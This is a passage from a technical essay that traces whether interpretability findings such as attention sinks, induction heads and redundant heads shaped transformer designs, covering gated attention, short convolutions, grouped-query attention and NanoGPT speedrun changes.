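Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) at Alibaba's Qwen team reached another remedy, described in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, by studying SwitchHead. In this earlier design, a gate chooses among several versions of the calculations in an attention head. Much of the improvement remained when the gate had only one version to choose, so the gate itself was evidently useful. They therefore put gates at five points in the attention layer and compared more than 30 variants.

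The best gate acts on each head's output, before the model combines the heads:

gated output = output × sigmoid(*xW*)

Here *x* is the current token's vector, *W* is a learned matrix, and sigmoid turns any number into one between 0 and 1. In models with 15 billion parameters trained on 400 billion tokens, this gate reduced perplexity from 6.026 to 5.761 and raised the MMLU score from 58.79 to 60.82. The 201 million parameters it added don't explain the gain, because adding the same number through extra heads only reduced perplexity to 5.953 and slightly lowered the MMLU score. A much smaller gate, with one number per head and 1.6 million parameters, reached a perplexity of 5.792.

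The gain was smaller in a 1.7-billion-parameter model without experts, trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, where perplexity fell from 6.180 to 6.130. But the gate also made training more stable. At one high learning rate, the ordinary model's training failed completely, while the gated model reached a lower perplexity than it did at a lower rate.

Qiu and colleagues then looked for the reasons. The gated heads often produced outputs near zero, which led them to suspect that the gate had taken over the job of the sink. In the ordinary model 46.7% of attention went to the first token, and in the best gated model only 4.8% did. Their other variants make it possible to check whether this is why the model improved:

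| Variant | Perplexity | MMLU | Attention to first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 6.026 | 58.79 | 46.7% |
| Gate on each head's output | 5.761 | 60.82 | 4.8% |
| The same, one number per head | 5.792 | 60.05 | 7.3% |
| The same, shared by all heads | 5.801 | 60.06 | 30.1% |
| Gate on the values | 5.820 | 59.17 | 29.7% |
| Gate that ignores the current token | 5.917 | 59.02 | 36.4% |
| Gate that never goes below 0.5 | 5.900 | 60.05 | 45.1% |

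Removing the sink can't fully explain the gains. The gate that never goes below 0.5 left the sink almost intact but still produced nearly half of the perplexity gain and more than half of the MMLU gain. The gate on the values produced over three quarters of the perplexity gain while much of the sink remained.

Qiu and colleagues offer another reason the gate helps, unrelated to sinks. A head multiplies each token's vector by one matrix to get its value and later multiplies the result by a second. Two such multiplications in a row can do no more than a single matrix could, and a gate between them removes that limit. Even rescaling each head's output to a standard size, which adds almost no parameters, reduced perplexity to 5.847.

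Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2025) eliminated attention sinks in models with 340 million parameters by replacing softmax with a function they call softpick. Standard benchmark scores stayed about the same, but the softpick models performed better than the softmax models once both were quantized, which was the benefit Bondarenko and colleagues had sought.

The strongest evidence that removing the sink helps comes from long texts. Qiu and colleagues first extended their models to handle 32,000 tokens, and at that length the gate barely changed performance (79.77 against 79.50). They then stretched the position embeddings to cover 128,000 tokens without further training. At the full length, the gated model scored 58.82 and the ordinary one 31.65. They suspect that sinks adapt badly when the embeddings change, but say they have no rigorous explanation.

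Their account of sinks is therefore largely an explanation added later. They knew the literature well, citing Xiao, Sun, Gu and Miller, and they name Bondarenko and colleagues' paper as the closest to their own. The Qualcomm gate is nearly the same as their version with one number per head. Knowing about sinks may have helped them recognize a promising gate, but by their own account they began with the leftover gain in SwitchHead and chose the best variant by its scores. Their experiments led them in 2025 to a gate that another team had derived from a finding in 2023. This is about the best evidence in this record of what would have happened without the finding.

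The gate went into Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, and later descriptions tend to reverse the order of events. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* lists the gate and the gpt-oss bias among approaches that aim to address the sink. Xiangming Gu, who led the 2024 analysis, gave a talk on why gpt-oss and Qwen3-Next were designed with sinks in mind. Someone who started with these sources could easily conclude that Alibaba's engineers had set out to remove sinks.

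Some researchers now do use the gate for that purpose. Hang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models*, wanted to start training with smaller random weights, but found that this strengthened the sink. In models with 1.5 billion parameters, the average share of attention on the first token rose by about 11 percentage points. They added the gate to remove the sink, and prediction error (the logarithm of perplexity) fell by about 0.047. With ordinary starting weights, the same gate reduced the error by only about 0.004. In this case, the finding about sinks did come before the decision to use the gate, although the gate already existed.

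### Building a better sink

Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, studied how a model recognises the first token, which they call position zero, before turning to design. To test whether heads learn to detect the special marker that many models put at the start of each text, they removed it from Llama-3.1-8B. The sink weakened only in the first two layers. From the third layer on, about 95% of heads still gave the first token more than 30% of their attention.

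Their explanation starts from the fact that the first token can attend only to itself, so its attention output is a single value vector. Later tokens get a weighted average of several vectors, which point in partly different directions and partly cancel. In a simplified model where every value vector has length 1 and α is the size of the part they share,

expected squared length of the output = α² + (1 − α²) × Σ *p*ᵢ²

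where the *p*ᵢ are the attention weights. For the first token the sum is 1, and so is the squared length. If a later token spreads its attention evenly over ten tokens, the sum is 0.1, and with α² = 0.5 the squared length is 0.55. Real models show the same tendency. In the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B the average length fell from 0.87 at the first token to 0.59 at position 64. The feed-forward parts of the first two layers then amplify this difference into a very large vector that always points the same way, which gives heads throughout the network a fixed target.

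Peng and colleagues derived two changes from this, neither of which adds parameters. The first is to stop training the model to predict the opening word from the start marker alone, which frees that position to serve as a sink. The second reserves 16 of the 2,048 entries in the residual stream for the first token and leaves the rest for the other tokens. They tested both changes on models with about a billion parameters, trained on 20 billion tokens at three learning rates, and gave the ordinary transformer extra parameters to match the gate's. The scores are averages over five multiple-choice tests, and the last column gives the share of heads with a strong sink at the lowest learning rate.

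| Model | Lowest rate | Middle rate | Highest rate | Heads with a sink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 52.26 | 53.38 | 54.03 | 54% |
| Gated attention | 54.55 | 55.36 | 55.97 | 0.5% |
| Reserved entries | 54.60 | 55.35 | 55.94 | 71% |
| No prediction from the marker | 53.93 | 53.92 | 55.43 | 51% |

The gate almost eliminated the sink and the reserved entries strengthened it, yet both improved the average score by about two points. So the sink probably does little harm. Models seem to benefit when heads have a dependable way to do nothing, and it may not matter much whether that is a gate or a well-made sink. Peng and colleagues argue that a stronger sink goes with better scores. Their own table doesn't fully support this, because dropping the prediction from the marker raised scores at all three learning rates but weakened the sink at two of them.

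The reserved entries also kept the vectors much shorter than in the ordinary model, although the sink was stronger. An earlier paper, *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025), had found that preventing massive activations from forming on Llama 3's first token made the sinks disappear. This ablation shows that Llama's sinks depend on massive activations, but evidently a model built differently can have sinks without them. Qiu and colleagues had reached the same conclusion with their gate on the values, which removed most of the massive activations but left much of the sink. In both cases, people building new designs corrected the interpretability account.

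With more training, the benefits nearly vanished. Peng and colleagues trained the models on 100 billion tokens and reported scores for the last three checkpoints. On average, the ordinary transformer scored 61.64, the gated model 61.61, and the best of the new versions, with 32 reserved entries, 61.72. Peng and colleagues write that their methods still consistently beat the ordinary transformer, but these averages don't support that. Every modified model did keep a lead on a sixth test, LAMBADA, in which the model must supply the last word of a passage. The most likely reason the other gains shrank is that an ordinary transformer eventually forms a good sink without help, so the changes mainly save training time.

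The study shows that someone who understands a mechanism can design a change that works about as well as the best one found by a large search, at least in small models with little training. The new designs also need less memory during training than the gate does. But they came a year later and still took trial and error. Peng and colleagues had no principled way to choose how many entries to reserve, and doubled the number for the longer runs because 16 worked poorly. No released model appears to use either change, and a laboratory that already has a gate or a softmax bias has little reason yet to switch.

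## Designs found independently or explained afterwards

Alibaba's engineers arrived at their attention gate by comparing variants, two years after another team had derived nearly the same gate from an interpretability finding. Two other devices in current models also closely fit interpretability findings. One gives each token some information about the token just before it, and the other lets several attention heads share their keys and values. The dates and the designers' own accounts mostly suggest that the findings did not lead to either device.

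### Why a model needs the previous token

In the "Harry Potter" example, the induction head needs an earlier head to copy information about "Harry" into the vector for "Potter", because a key computed from the word "Potter" alone doesn't show that "Harry" came before it. Attending to the first "Harry" instead doesn't work, since a transformer computes that position's vector without seeing any later word.

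Copying from the previous token is a wasteful job for an attention head, which scores every earlier token only to pick the one next door. A cheaper method is to mix each key with the one before it:

key used for token *j* = *g* × key of token *j* + (1 − *g*) × key of token *j* − 1

Here *g* is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns. If *g* is 0.5, half of the key for "Potter" comes from "Harry", so a later "Harry" can match that key without an earlier layer.

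A short convolution does the same thing for a few more tokens, and separately for each entry of the vector:

new vector *t* = *w*₀ × vector *t* + *w*₁ × vector (*t* − 1) + *w*₂ × vector (*t* − 2) + *w*₃ × vector (*t* − 3)

Each *w* is a list of learned weights, and × means entry-by-entry multiplication. In a model whose vectors have 4,096 entries, this takes 16,384 weights, whereas the matrix that computes one layer's queries can have nearly 17 million.

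In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) ran a small copying test on texts of 500 tokens. A one-layer transformer needed vectors with at least 128 entries to solve it. Adding either a short convolution or a second layer made 16 entries enough.

### Who found it, and when

The earliest relevant design is the token shift in RWKV, a language model without standard attention that Bo Peng developed largely on his own. In code from August 2021, Peng replaced half of the entries in each token's vector with those of the previous token. He said that a token's vector is used both to predict the next token and to store information for later ones, and that the shift lets different entries specialise.

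A month later, *Primer* (So, Mańke and colleagues, 2021) reported a convolution over three tokens that no person had proposed. The researchers wanted to cut the cost of training and used an evolutionary search to design the model. The search started with copies of the transformer, written as programs of basic operations such as addition and matrix multiplication, and altered them at random. It scored each program by its perplexity after a fixed training budget and kept altering the better ones. After about 25,000 programs, the researchers retrained the top 100 and chose the best.

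Two of the winner's changes accounted for most of its advantage. One squared the output of the feed-forward layer's activation function, and the other applied a short convolution to the queries, keys and values. At 500 million parameters, the new model matched a standard one with about a quarter of the training compute. No theory of why changes worked guided the search, and the winning program also contained some that made no difference, such as multiplying some vectors by −1.12.

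Both designs were public before Elhage and colleagues first described induction heads in December 2021. In that article, three months after Primer's design was published, they pointed out that its convolution would let an induction head work without an earlier layer. In their 2024 paper on RWKV's fifth and sixth versions, RWKV's developers cited Elhage and colleagues and wrote that token shift makes induction heads possible within a single layer.

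An earlier finding could still have influenced these designs. In 2019, Kevin Clark and colleagues reported that some heads in BERT mostly attend to the neighbouring token, so Peng and the Google team could have known that models use attention for this. The finding can't have mattered much for Primer, though, since the search selected for perplexity alone.

The mixed keys in the formula above come from the March 2022 paper by Olsson and colleagues, who called them "smeared keys". They were testing a theory, not trying to improve a product. If induction heads cause most in-context learning, then a change that makes such heads easier to form should bring the improvement forward. Ordinary one-layer models never show the sudden jump in in-context learning, but with smeared keys they did, and in larger models the jump came earlier in training. Some of the same researchers had just written about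 Primer's convolution, so the engineering may even have suggested the experiment. (Entrants in an open training competition later used a similar "smear" module.)

H3's short memory followed in December 2022, with induction heads as an acknowledged inspiration. Mamba's convolution came from H3. Allen-Zhu's version, the Canon layer, appeared in May 2025. It adds the convolution's result to the original vector and can be placed at four points in each layer: before attention, inside attention, before the feed-forward part and inside the feed-forward part.

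| Date | Design | How the designers reached it | Connection with induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | RWKV's token shift | Peng's own experiments | Later explanation, in 2024 |
| September 2021 | Primer's convolution | Automated search | Later explanation, in December 2021 |
| March 2022 | Smeared keys | Test of a theory about induction heads | Direct, but as an experiment |
| December 2022 | H3's short memory | Exercises based on induction heads | Source |
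| May 2025 | Canon layers | Small artificial training tasks | None cited, possibly indirect through H3 |

Canon layers are the hardest to grade. Allen-Zhu's explanation of why recall takes two attention layers follows almost the same steps as the induction head papers, but he cites neither Elhage nor Olsson and colleagues. He traces the idea to his earlier work with Yuanzhi Li, in which averaging the last few tokens worked surprisingly well on artificial grammars. He and Li also probed what the models represented in that work, so the background to Canon layers did include some study of network internals.

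Allen-Zhu credits the convolution to Mamba and gated linear attention, traces both to H3, and uses software from the H3 project. He learned of Primer only after releasing the first version of his paper. Primer, which was public 15 months before H3, shows that the short convolution could be invented without the work on induction heads. But Allen-Zhu got it from the H3 line, which did draw on that work, so interpretability may have helped spread the short convolution more than it helped invent it.

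### What the convolution is worth

When Allen-Zhu removed the small convolution from Mamba-2, the model's performance fell to the level of plain gated linear attention, a much simpler design. He concluded that the convolution contributed more to Mamba-2's performance than the state space memory did.

The evidence for ordinary transformers comes from a larger study in a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, for which Allen-Zhu (2026) trained 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on at least a trillion tokens each. With Canon layers, an 8-billion-parameter transformer matched the standard version's MMLU score with about 30% fewer training tokens. Its final score was 62.4, compared with 60.6 for the standard version, and at 3 billion parameters the scores were 56.1 and 53.2. The layers added less than 0.2% to the parameter count and 2.1–3.3% to the time per training step. The models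 with Canon layers also applied rotary embeddings to only a quarter of each head's entries, which may account for part of the gain.

Easier recall probably isn't the main reason for these gains. In his earlier experiments, Allen-Zhu trained models to follow chains of links within a text, where a one-step question is associative recall. Sometimes the convolution made no difference to one-step questions but helped a lot with questions of two to 16 steps. Using it only in the first layer recovered little of the benefit, and replacing its learned weights with fixed random ones still gave large gains. Since the convolution can save at most one attention layer on recall, he argues that it mainly helps the network learn, by giving training signals a short path back to earlier tokens. Whether or not he is right, the induction-head account explains why the convolution is useful for one task but leaves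 most of its measured benefit unexplained.

Short convolutions have only recently entered mainstream transformers, although the linear layers of many hybrids already had them. In July 2026, the American company Thinking Machines released Inkling, an open-weight model with 975 billion parameters. It has convolutions after the keys and values and on the outputs of the attention and feed-forward parts. Raschka remarked at the time that he had seen convolutions in every block less often in other models. By November there was a second large example, a 535-billion-parameter model from the open project Marin. According to Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, it applies convolutions to the keys and to the outputs of the same two parts.

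Thinking Machines says only that it chose Inkling's departures from the usual design for "efficiency and long-context performance". It cites two papers for the model's position embeddings and none for the convolutions. Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* (2026) suggests that the convolution handles nearby text so the other parts don't have to, but this is a third party's account. Allen-Zhu notes that both models came out after he had released his results. Their developers may have drawn on his work, but they also put some convolutions in places he had not used, so the order of events doesn't establish whether they did.

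### Sharing keys and values between heads

Nearly every model discussed so far that uses standard attention also uses grouped-query attention or something that does the same job. Grouped-query attention looks like a natural response to two analyses of translation models and BERT from May 2019. Paul Michel and colleagues found that they could remove 20–40% of the attention heads from trained models with little loss in performance, and that some layers worked with a single head. Elena Voita and colleagues removed 38 of the 48 encoder heads in an English–Russian translation model and lost only 0.15 points of BLEU, a score for similarity to human translations. If many heads are redundant, giving each one separate keys and values seems wasteful.

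In November of that year, Shazeer (2019), in *Fast Transformer Decoding*, proposed exactly such a saving. In multi-query attention, every head keeps its own queries but all the heads in a layer share one set of keys and values. His reason was the time chips spend fetching data. A model that generates text one token at a time has to reload all the stored keys and values at each step, and chips can calculate far faster than they can read memory. Leaving out constant factors, he worked out the amount of memory access per arithmetic operation:

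ordinary attention: *n*/*d* + 1/*b*

multi-query attention: 1/*d* + *n*/(*dh*) + 1/*b*

Here *n* is the length of the text, *d* is the size of the vectors, *b* is the number of texts processed together and *h* is the number of heads. When *n* and *d* are both 1,024, *b* is 128 and *h* is 8, the ratio falls from about 1.01 to 0.13. In Shazeer's translation experiment, the time to generate a token fell from 46 to 3.8 microseconds.

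Neither analysis is among the six works Shazeer cites. He hardly needed them to get the idea of economising on heads, since he had proposed multi-head attention for the original transformer, and the 2017 paper on that model had already compared different numbers of heads.

His results also fit the analyses less well than one might expect. The obvious design to draw from redundant heads is a model with fewer heads, and Shazeer tried that as a simpler way to shrink the keys and values. All the models had the same number of parameters:

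| Translation model | Log perplexity | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Eight heads | 1.424 | 26.7 |
| Eight heads, shared keys and values | 1.439 | 26.5 |
| Four smaller heads | 1.488 | 26.1 |
| Two smaller heads | 1.480 | 26.2 |
| One head | 1.518 | 25.8 |

Training with fewer heads hurt performance more than sharing keys and values across heads, and the results for language modelling were similar. This doesn't contradict Michel or Voita and their colleagues, who removed heads only after the model had trained with them. But an engineer who applied their findings most directly, by building a model with fewer heads, would have ended up with one of the worse models in the table.

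Grouped-query attention is a compromise between multi-head and multi-query attention. In *GQA*, Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2023) divided the heads into groups and gave each group its own keys and values. They again cited memory bandwidth as a reason, along with the lower quality and unstable training they had seen with multi-query attention. They converted a trained model by averaging the keys and values in each group, then training for another 5% of the original steps. With eight groups, the converted model took 0.28 seconds per sample and averaged 47.1 on their tests. The original took 1.51 seconds and scored 47.2, and the multi-query version took 0.24 seconds and scored 46.6.

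Redundancy between heads might help explain why averaging them does so little damage, but Ainslie and colleagues don't say so, and they cite neither of the 2019 analyses. The closest they come is citing a 2023 paper by Jinjie Ni and colleagues, who started from evidence that heads were redundant and grouped them to save computation. Ainslie and colleagues mention it as one of several works on grouping heads that did not focus on keys and values, so it counts as a *background citation*. They also report that Markus Rabe had developed grouped-query attention independently. On the published record, both designs are independent discoveries.

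### Findings that spread without citations

Two related papers from the same year can look like a finding and its application even if neither influenced the other. Suppose researchers publish ten findings about attention heads in a year, and engineers publish ten changes to attention. If one in 20 of the 100 possible pairs happens to fit together, five pairs will look related in this way, and the finding will come first in about half of them. Anyone who starts with the matches and works backwards will see influence whether or not there was any.

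Defenders of interpretability can reasonably reply that engineers pick up ideas from talks, colleagues and social media, and rarely cite what everyone around them already believes. By late 2019, people who worked on transformers may already have known that heads were partly redundant. That could have made Shazeer more willing to try sharing keys and values, or others more willing to adopt the idea. The six references in his paper don't rule this out. Allen-Zhu's explanation of recall may be a later example, since by 2025 many researchers who had never read the original papers knew about the two-layer mechanism. The survey by Mosbach and colleagues lends the reply some support, because most respondents outside interpretability said the field gave them research ideas.

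The reply doesn't cover designs that came before the finding, such as token shift and Primer's convolution, unless it appeals to older and vaguer findings. It is also weaker where a search chose the design. People selected the operations and the starting point for Primer, but their beliefs about attention heads did not affect which programs survived. For the reply to explain multi-query attention, the shared belief would have to have led Shazeer to pass over the option it most directly suggested and choose a different one.

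The larger difficulty is that interpretability findings can influence a design without leaving a trace, and almost no record can rule this out. Ideas also spread from engineering to interpretability. Shazeer's reasoning about heads came partly from having designed them, and interpretability researchers learned about transformers from engineers before analyzing any themselves. It seems reasonable to widen the range of plausible estimates to allow for uncited influence, but to raise the estimate for a particular design only when someone who worked on it confirms the influence.

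### Engineering that made networks easier to read

Engineering changes can also help interpretability unintentionally. Alibaba's gate, for example, almost removed the attention sink. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, who took part in some of the best-known early work on image models, makes a much broader claim of this kind.

That early work found many polysemantic neurons, which respond to apparently unrelated things. The most famous one responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the theory that a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same neurons. If that is right, researchers can't study neurons directly and must first train a second model to separate the concepts.

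In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from October 2026, Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1, the image classifier on which much of this work relied. He blames flaws in its architecture, which made the later layers overflow, and weak tools, which made the result look worse than it was. He retrained the model with architectural changes that engineers have since developed to help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same. He could then easily interpret 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer, whereas he and his colleagues had found almost none they could interpret in the original. He saw the same pattern in versions that differed in size by a factor of 300. Smaller networks had neurons for broader concepts, such as cars in general, while larger ones had neurons for particular kinds of car.

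Because size and data stayed fixed, this is fairly strong evidence that the architecture made the difference, although it rests on judgements about what counts as easy to interpret. The evidence from language models is less informative about architecture. Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, a model from Alibaba, about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron) have one main function and only 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project he had started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in an older model. The tools improved a great deal between the two estimates, so comparing them doesn't show how much clearer the neurons themselves became. Cammarata also warns that the percentages depend on the chosen thresholds, and he presents the essay as a working hypothesis.

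In the LessWrong post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praised the work but objected that its conclusions depend on the texts Goodfire used. A neuron that looks simple on ordinary documents may behave quite differently on unusual ones. The writer wanted to see results for patterns that a model has to learn from its prompt, random words, system prompts and attempts to bypass safety training, which matter most if the purpose is to anticipate dangerous behaviour. The writer also suggested checking whether an explanation of a neuron predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. Nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether the methods work on those laboratories' unpublished architectures, the writer noted, but expected at least some of the methods to carry over.

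These objections apply mainly to the claim that language models are now easy to understand. They apply less to the comparison of image models, in which changes made to improve learning also made neurons easier to interpret. If that result holds for other models, architectures that perform well will often be easier to interpret, even where interpretability research contributed nothing to their design.

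## Measured gains in an open training competition

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the least time. Nearly every change to the winning program has an author, a before-and-after time and some stated reason, so it is possible to ask what share of the improvement came from interpretability findings. Company reports, by contrast, rarely give a measured effect for each change, and research papers mostly describe recommended changes.

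### Rules and records

In *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, Bernstein and colleagues, 2024), entrants use eight NVIDIA H100 chips to train a model whose prediction error (the logarithm of perplexity) on held-out web text is at most 3.28, or a perplexity of about 26.6. The engineer Andrej Karpathy had reached that level in 45 minutes when he reproduced the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. Entrants may change almost anything except the data. Because results vary from run to run, they must submit enough runs to show, at the 1% significance level, that their average error meets the target.

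A change can save time by making each training step faster. It can also lower the error, which lets the entrant cut training steps until the error rises back to 3.28. Both kinds of improvement are therefore measured in seconds saved, so entrants can compare a new kind of attention with a faster way of loading data.

The record fell from 45 minutes in May 2024 to just under three minutes in January 2025, and the number of training tokens from 10 billion to 0.73 billion. Many of the early gains came from components that were already standard elsewhere, such as rotary embeddings. The time then stayed near three minutes until July 2025. Over the next three months it dropped to about 2 minutes 20 seconds. Larry Dial, who made most of the changes, described them in *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* (2025). The record had fallen to 39.9 seconds by 28 October 2026, when *N-gram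 hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) cut it to 6.7 seconds.

### Sixteen changes and 28 seconds

Dial lists 16 changes and gives a rough estimate, to the nearest half second, of the time each one saved.

| Change | Seconds saved | What it does, or why it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic attention windows | 4 | Lets each layer look further back as training goes on, and further still afterwards |
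| Different batch sizes | 4 | Updates some parameters only every other step, so the chips exchange less data |
| Document alignment | 3 | Starts every training sample at the beginning of a document |
| FlashAttention 3 | 3 | Faster software for computing attention |
| Backout | 2 | Subtracts part of the earlier layers' output before the final prediction |
| Smear module | 1.5 | Gives each token some information about the one before it |
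| Dropped feed-forward layer | 1.5 | Removes the layer that mattered least in an ablation |
| Reshaped parameters | 1.5 | Avoids sending padding between chips |
| Background data loading | 1.5 | Prepares the next data while the chips are busy |
| Resized list of scalars | 1.5 | Probably suits the chips' memory better |
| Polar Express | 1 | A more accurate calculation inside the Muon optimizer |
| Gate on skip connections | 1 | Starts the shortcuts between layers at a lower strength |
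| Symmetric multiplication | 1 | Computes half of a symmetric matrix and copies the rest |
| Sparse attention gate | 0.5 | Lets an attention head do nothing |
| Lower-precision numbers | 0.5 | Speeds up some calculations |
| Grouped optimizer steps | 0.5 | Updates several parameters at once |

The estimates add up to 28 seconds, of which Dial classes 19 as machine learning and 9 as engineering. Most of the changes help for reasons unrelated to what a trained network computes. One example is the resized list of learned scalars, which set the strength of various connections in the model. The model has fewer than 100 of these scalars, and Dial noticed that the running time depended on whether the program stored 56, 64 or 72 of them. He doesn't fully understand why, but he estimates that resizing the list saved as much time as the smear module.

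### The two changes with the clearest link to interpretability

The smear module is close to an ideal case of a finding used as a source. Dial starts from the observation that several heads in a transformer often end up attending only to the previous token, and says that attention is an inefficient way to do this. The module does the job once, before the first layer:

new vector of a token = its own vector + *g* × vector of the previous token

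*g* = λ × sigmoid(*w* · first 12 entries of the token's own vector)

Here λ is a learned number and *w* is a list of 12 learned weights. The module can therefore mix in more of the previous token for some words than for others. *g* averages only 0.07, so the contribution is small, but Dial estimates that the module saved 1.5 seconds.

Dial gives previous-token heads, which researchers had described years earlier, as his reason. He cites no particular paper for them, and by then they were common knowledge among people who work on transformers. Engineers had also built several devices of this kind, some before anyone described induction heads, so inventing one did not require the finding.

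Dial added the sparse attention gate because attention has no built-in way to do nothing, which is the usual explanation of attention sinks. It is nearly the same as Alibaba's gate with one number per head, but is called "sparse" because it reads only the first 12 of the 768 entries in the current token's vector. With six heads, it needs only 72 weights per layer. Dial writes that other remedies either didn't work with FlashAttention 3 or took too long to compute, and that this one greatly reduced the attention going to the marker at the start of each text. He estimates that the gate shortened training by half a second.

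Together the two changes account for 2 of the 28 seconds, or about 7%. That saving is a little over 1% of a run that took nearly three minutes.

Brunborg's list of every record time since January 2025 provides a check on these estimates. While entrants made the 16 changes, the record fell by 32.3 seconds, from 173.8 to 141.5. The record set with the gate beat the previous one by 0.3 seconds, and the record set with the smear module beat the one before it by 1.1 seconds. By these figures, the two changes contributed about 4% of the fall.

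### A wider count

Two more changes have some connection to the network's internals. Backout saved an estimated 2 seconds, and removing a feed-forward layer saved an estimated 1.5. Counting them brings the total to 5.5 of 28 seconds, or about 20%, but the case for including either is not strong.

Dial explains backout in terms of the residual stream. Whatever an early layer adds to the stream provides context for later layers, but it also stays there until the end and affects the final prediction. Information that is useful for the first purpose may get in the way of the second. Backout therefore subtracts some of it just before the prediction:

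final vector = vector after the last layer − λ × vector after layer 8

The model learns a λ of about 0.5, which removes half of what the first two thirds of the layers contributed. This sounds like a design derived from an understanding of the residual stream.

Dial credits the core idea to Sebastian Müller, who was working on a larger version of the contest with a 16-layer model. Müller first tried placing an earlier layer's output alongside the last layer's, which doubled the number of inputs to the final step. This lowered the error but made the model much too slow. He then tried a weighted sum of the two outputs, with weights that could be positive or negative. He tested the earlier layers one at a time and kept the one that gave the lowest error. Over 22 runs, the learned weights averaged about 0.80 for the last layer and −0.28 for the earlier one, so on average the model subtracted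 part of the earlier layer's output.

Dial suggested the explanation in a comment on Müller's submission, after the gain had appeared. Müller then tested it by applying a function that prevented an exact subtraction, and the benefit disappeared, as the explanation predicts. Another experiment was ambiguous. When he let the model use several earlier layers at once, the average weight on his original layer became positive, which doesn't fit the simple form of the explanation very well. He still thought the explanation was very likely true. It may be, but on this evidence backout counts as a *later explanation*. Dial already had the explanation when he brought the technique to the smaller model, so it could have encouraged him to try.

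The dropped layer is a doubtful case for a different reason. The entrant EmelyanenkoK ran an ablation, found that the first feed-forward layer had the least effect of any, removed it, and added some training steps to make up part of the loss. Dial doesn't say which kind of ablation this was, but either kind would have shown only how much the layer mattered, not what it did. Engineers have long removed parts to see whether they are needed, and entrants in this contest had already dropped an attention layer in December 2024.

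Record times don't show how much backout adds to the wider count, because the record that introduced it, which saved 5.3 seconds, also included the resized scalars and other tuning. The four changes account for 13% of the measured fall if backout is credited with Dial's figure of 2 seconds, and 24% if it is credited with all 5.3.

Two more changes have a partial link to interpretability. One of Dial's three reasons for document alignment is that it keeps the opening marker within view, and for this he cites *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*. His changes to the attention windows also drew on observations about what the layers were doing. Including both entries in full would raise the total to 12.5 seconds, or 45%, but that would be far too generous. Document alignment also makes training steadier by drawing each step from more documents, and the window entry combines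 four separate submissions. The share therefore depends heavily on the rule for counting. The advantage of the 7% figure is that the designer gave a known fact about trained networks as the main reason for both changes it covers.

### Working backwards from the data

The attention windows involve a kind of interpretability that doesn't show up in citations. Dial advises people who want to improve an already optimised model to "work backwards from the data". Someone who applies one paper after another will have much the same ideas as everyone else testing ideas. Looking at particular pieces of text, and at what the model does with them, gives a different starting point.

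Dial's example is an invented-sounding web address that occurred twice in a text. The model predicted it perfectly the second time. Dial traced how it did this, and says this gave him a new view of what the last layer was doing, which led to the improvements in the attention window after training.

Most of the model's attention layers look back over a short window, and a few look back over a long one. Both windows grow during training, and when training ends the long one increases from 1,408 tokens to 2,560. Half of the entries in each head's queries and keys carry no information about position. Dial observed that the long-window layers mostly use those entries, for tasks such as finding similar content wherever it occurs. Such a layer should work well with a longer window than it trained on, and the longer window gives it more chances to find the first occurrence of text to be copied.

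By a rough estimate, this extension saved about 2 seconds. Brunborg lists a gain of 3.6 seconds for the record that first lengthened the last layer's window after training, but that record also introduced background data loading. Dial attributes 1.5 seconds of the gain to data loading. If the estimate is right, inspecting one prediction in his own model saved Dial about as much time as the smear module and the gate combined.

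Dial has studied other models in more depth. In comments on LessWrong, where he posts as larry-dial, he describes examining a massive activation in GPT-2, a single entry that reaches about 3,000 at the first token. He changed its size and found that a larger value increased attention to the first token in every layer and head. He concluded that later tokens push the value up during training because their attention has to go somewhere. This intervention supports a causal claim, so it would count as interpretability even under the stricter definition that Barez and colleagues use. He also wondered why designers don't give language models dedicated parameters for attention sinks.

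Most of his advice, though, is about testing quickly. He recommends asking only whether an idea is plausible before trying it, because he thinks the best way to have a good idea is to have 20 bad ones first. He also recommends giving a model more options and letting training determine which it uses. The smear module, the gate and backout all fit this advice, since a learned number sets how much the model uses each one. An entrant who works this way needs only enough understanding to think of something to try. Dial wrote the post after the results, so some of the reasons in it may be neater than the ones he had at the time.

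### Later records

The clearest use of an interpretability finding came in December 2025, two months after Dial's post, when Dial, writing as ClassicLarry (2025), introduced the "partial key offset" in *New WR 128.8s*. In the long-window layers, half of the entries in each token's key come from the previous token's key. Like the smeared keys of Olsson and colleagues, this lets an induction head work without help from an earlier layer.

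A comment in the code gives this as the purpose of the shift. Dial limited it to the long-window layers because they are "primarily responsible for induction" and the extra overhead wasn't worthwhile elsewhere. When another entrant asked whether induction heads normally need two layers, he pointed to an illustrated explanation of them and remarked that the usual mechanism looked convoluted for such a simple idea. Because the comment is part of the submission, it is better evidence of where the idea came from than an account written afterwards would be.

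Dial, who had thought the offset might be new, soon found a similar earlier shift in *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling* (2024), designed using an analysis of induction heads. According to the paper, many works analyse induction heads but few use the analysis to modify transformers. Another entrant pointed to code by Bo Peng, the developer of RWKV, that also shifted half of the entries, and dated it to 2020. If that date is right, Peng built something very similar before anyone had described induction heads.

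Dial's submission combined the offset with four smaller updates. It dropped 50 training steps of 60 milliseconds each, and he put the overall saving at about 2.4 seconds. In Brunborg's list, the same record improves on the previous one by only 1.4 seconds. The figures differ because Dial re-timed the previous record on his own, slightly slower machine. His comparison is probably fairer, but the one-second discrepancy is about as large as the smear module's entire effect, so the percentages above can't be very precise.

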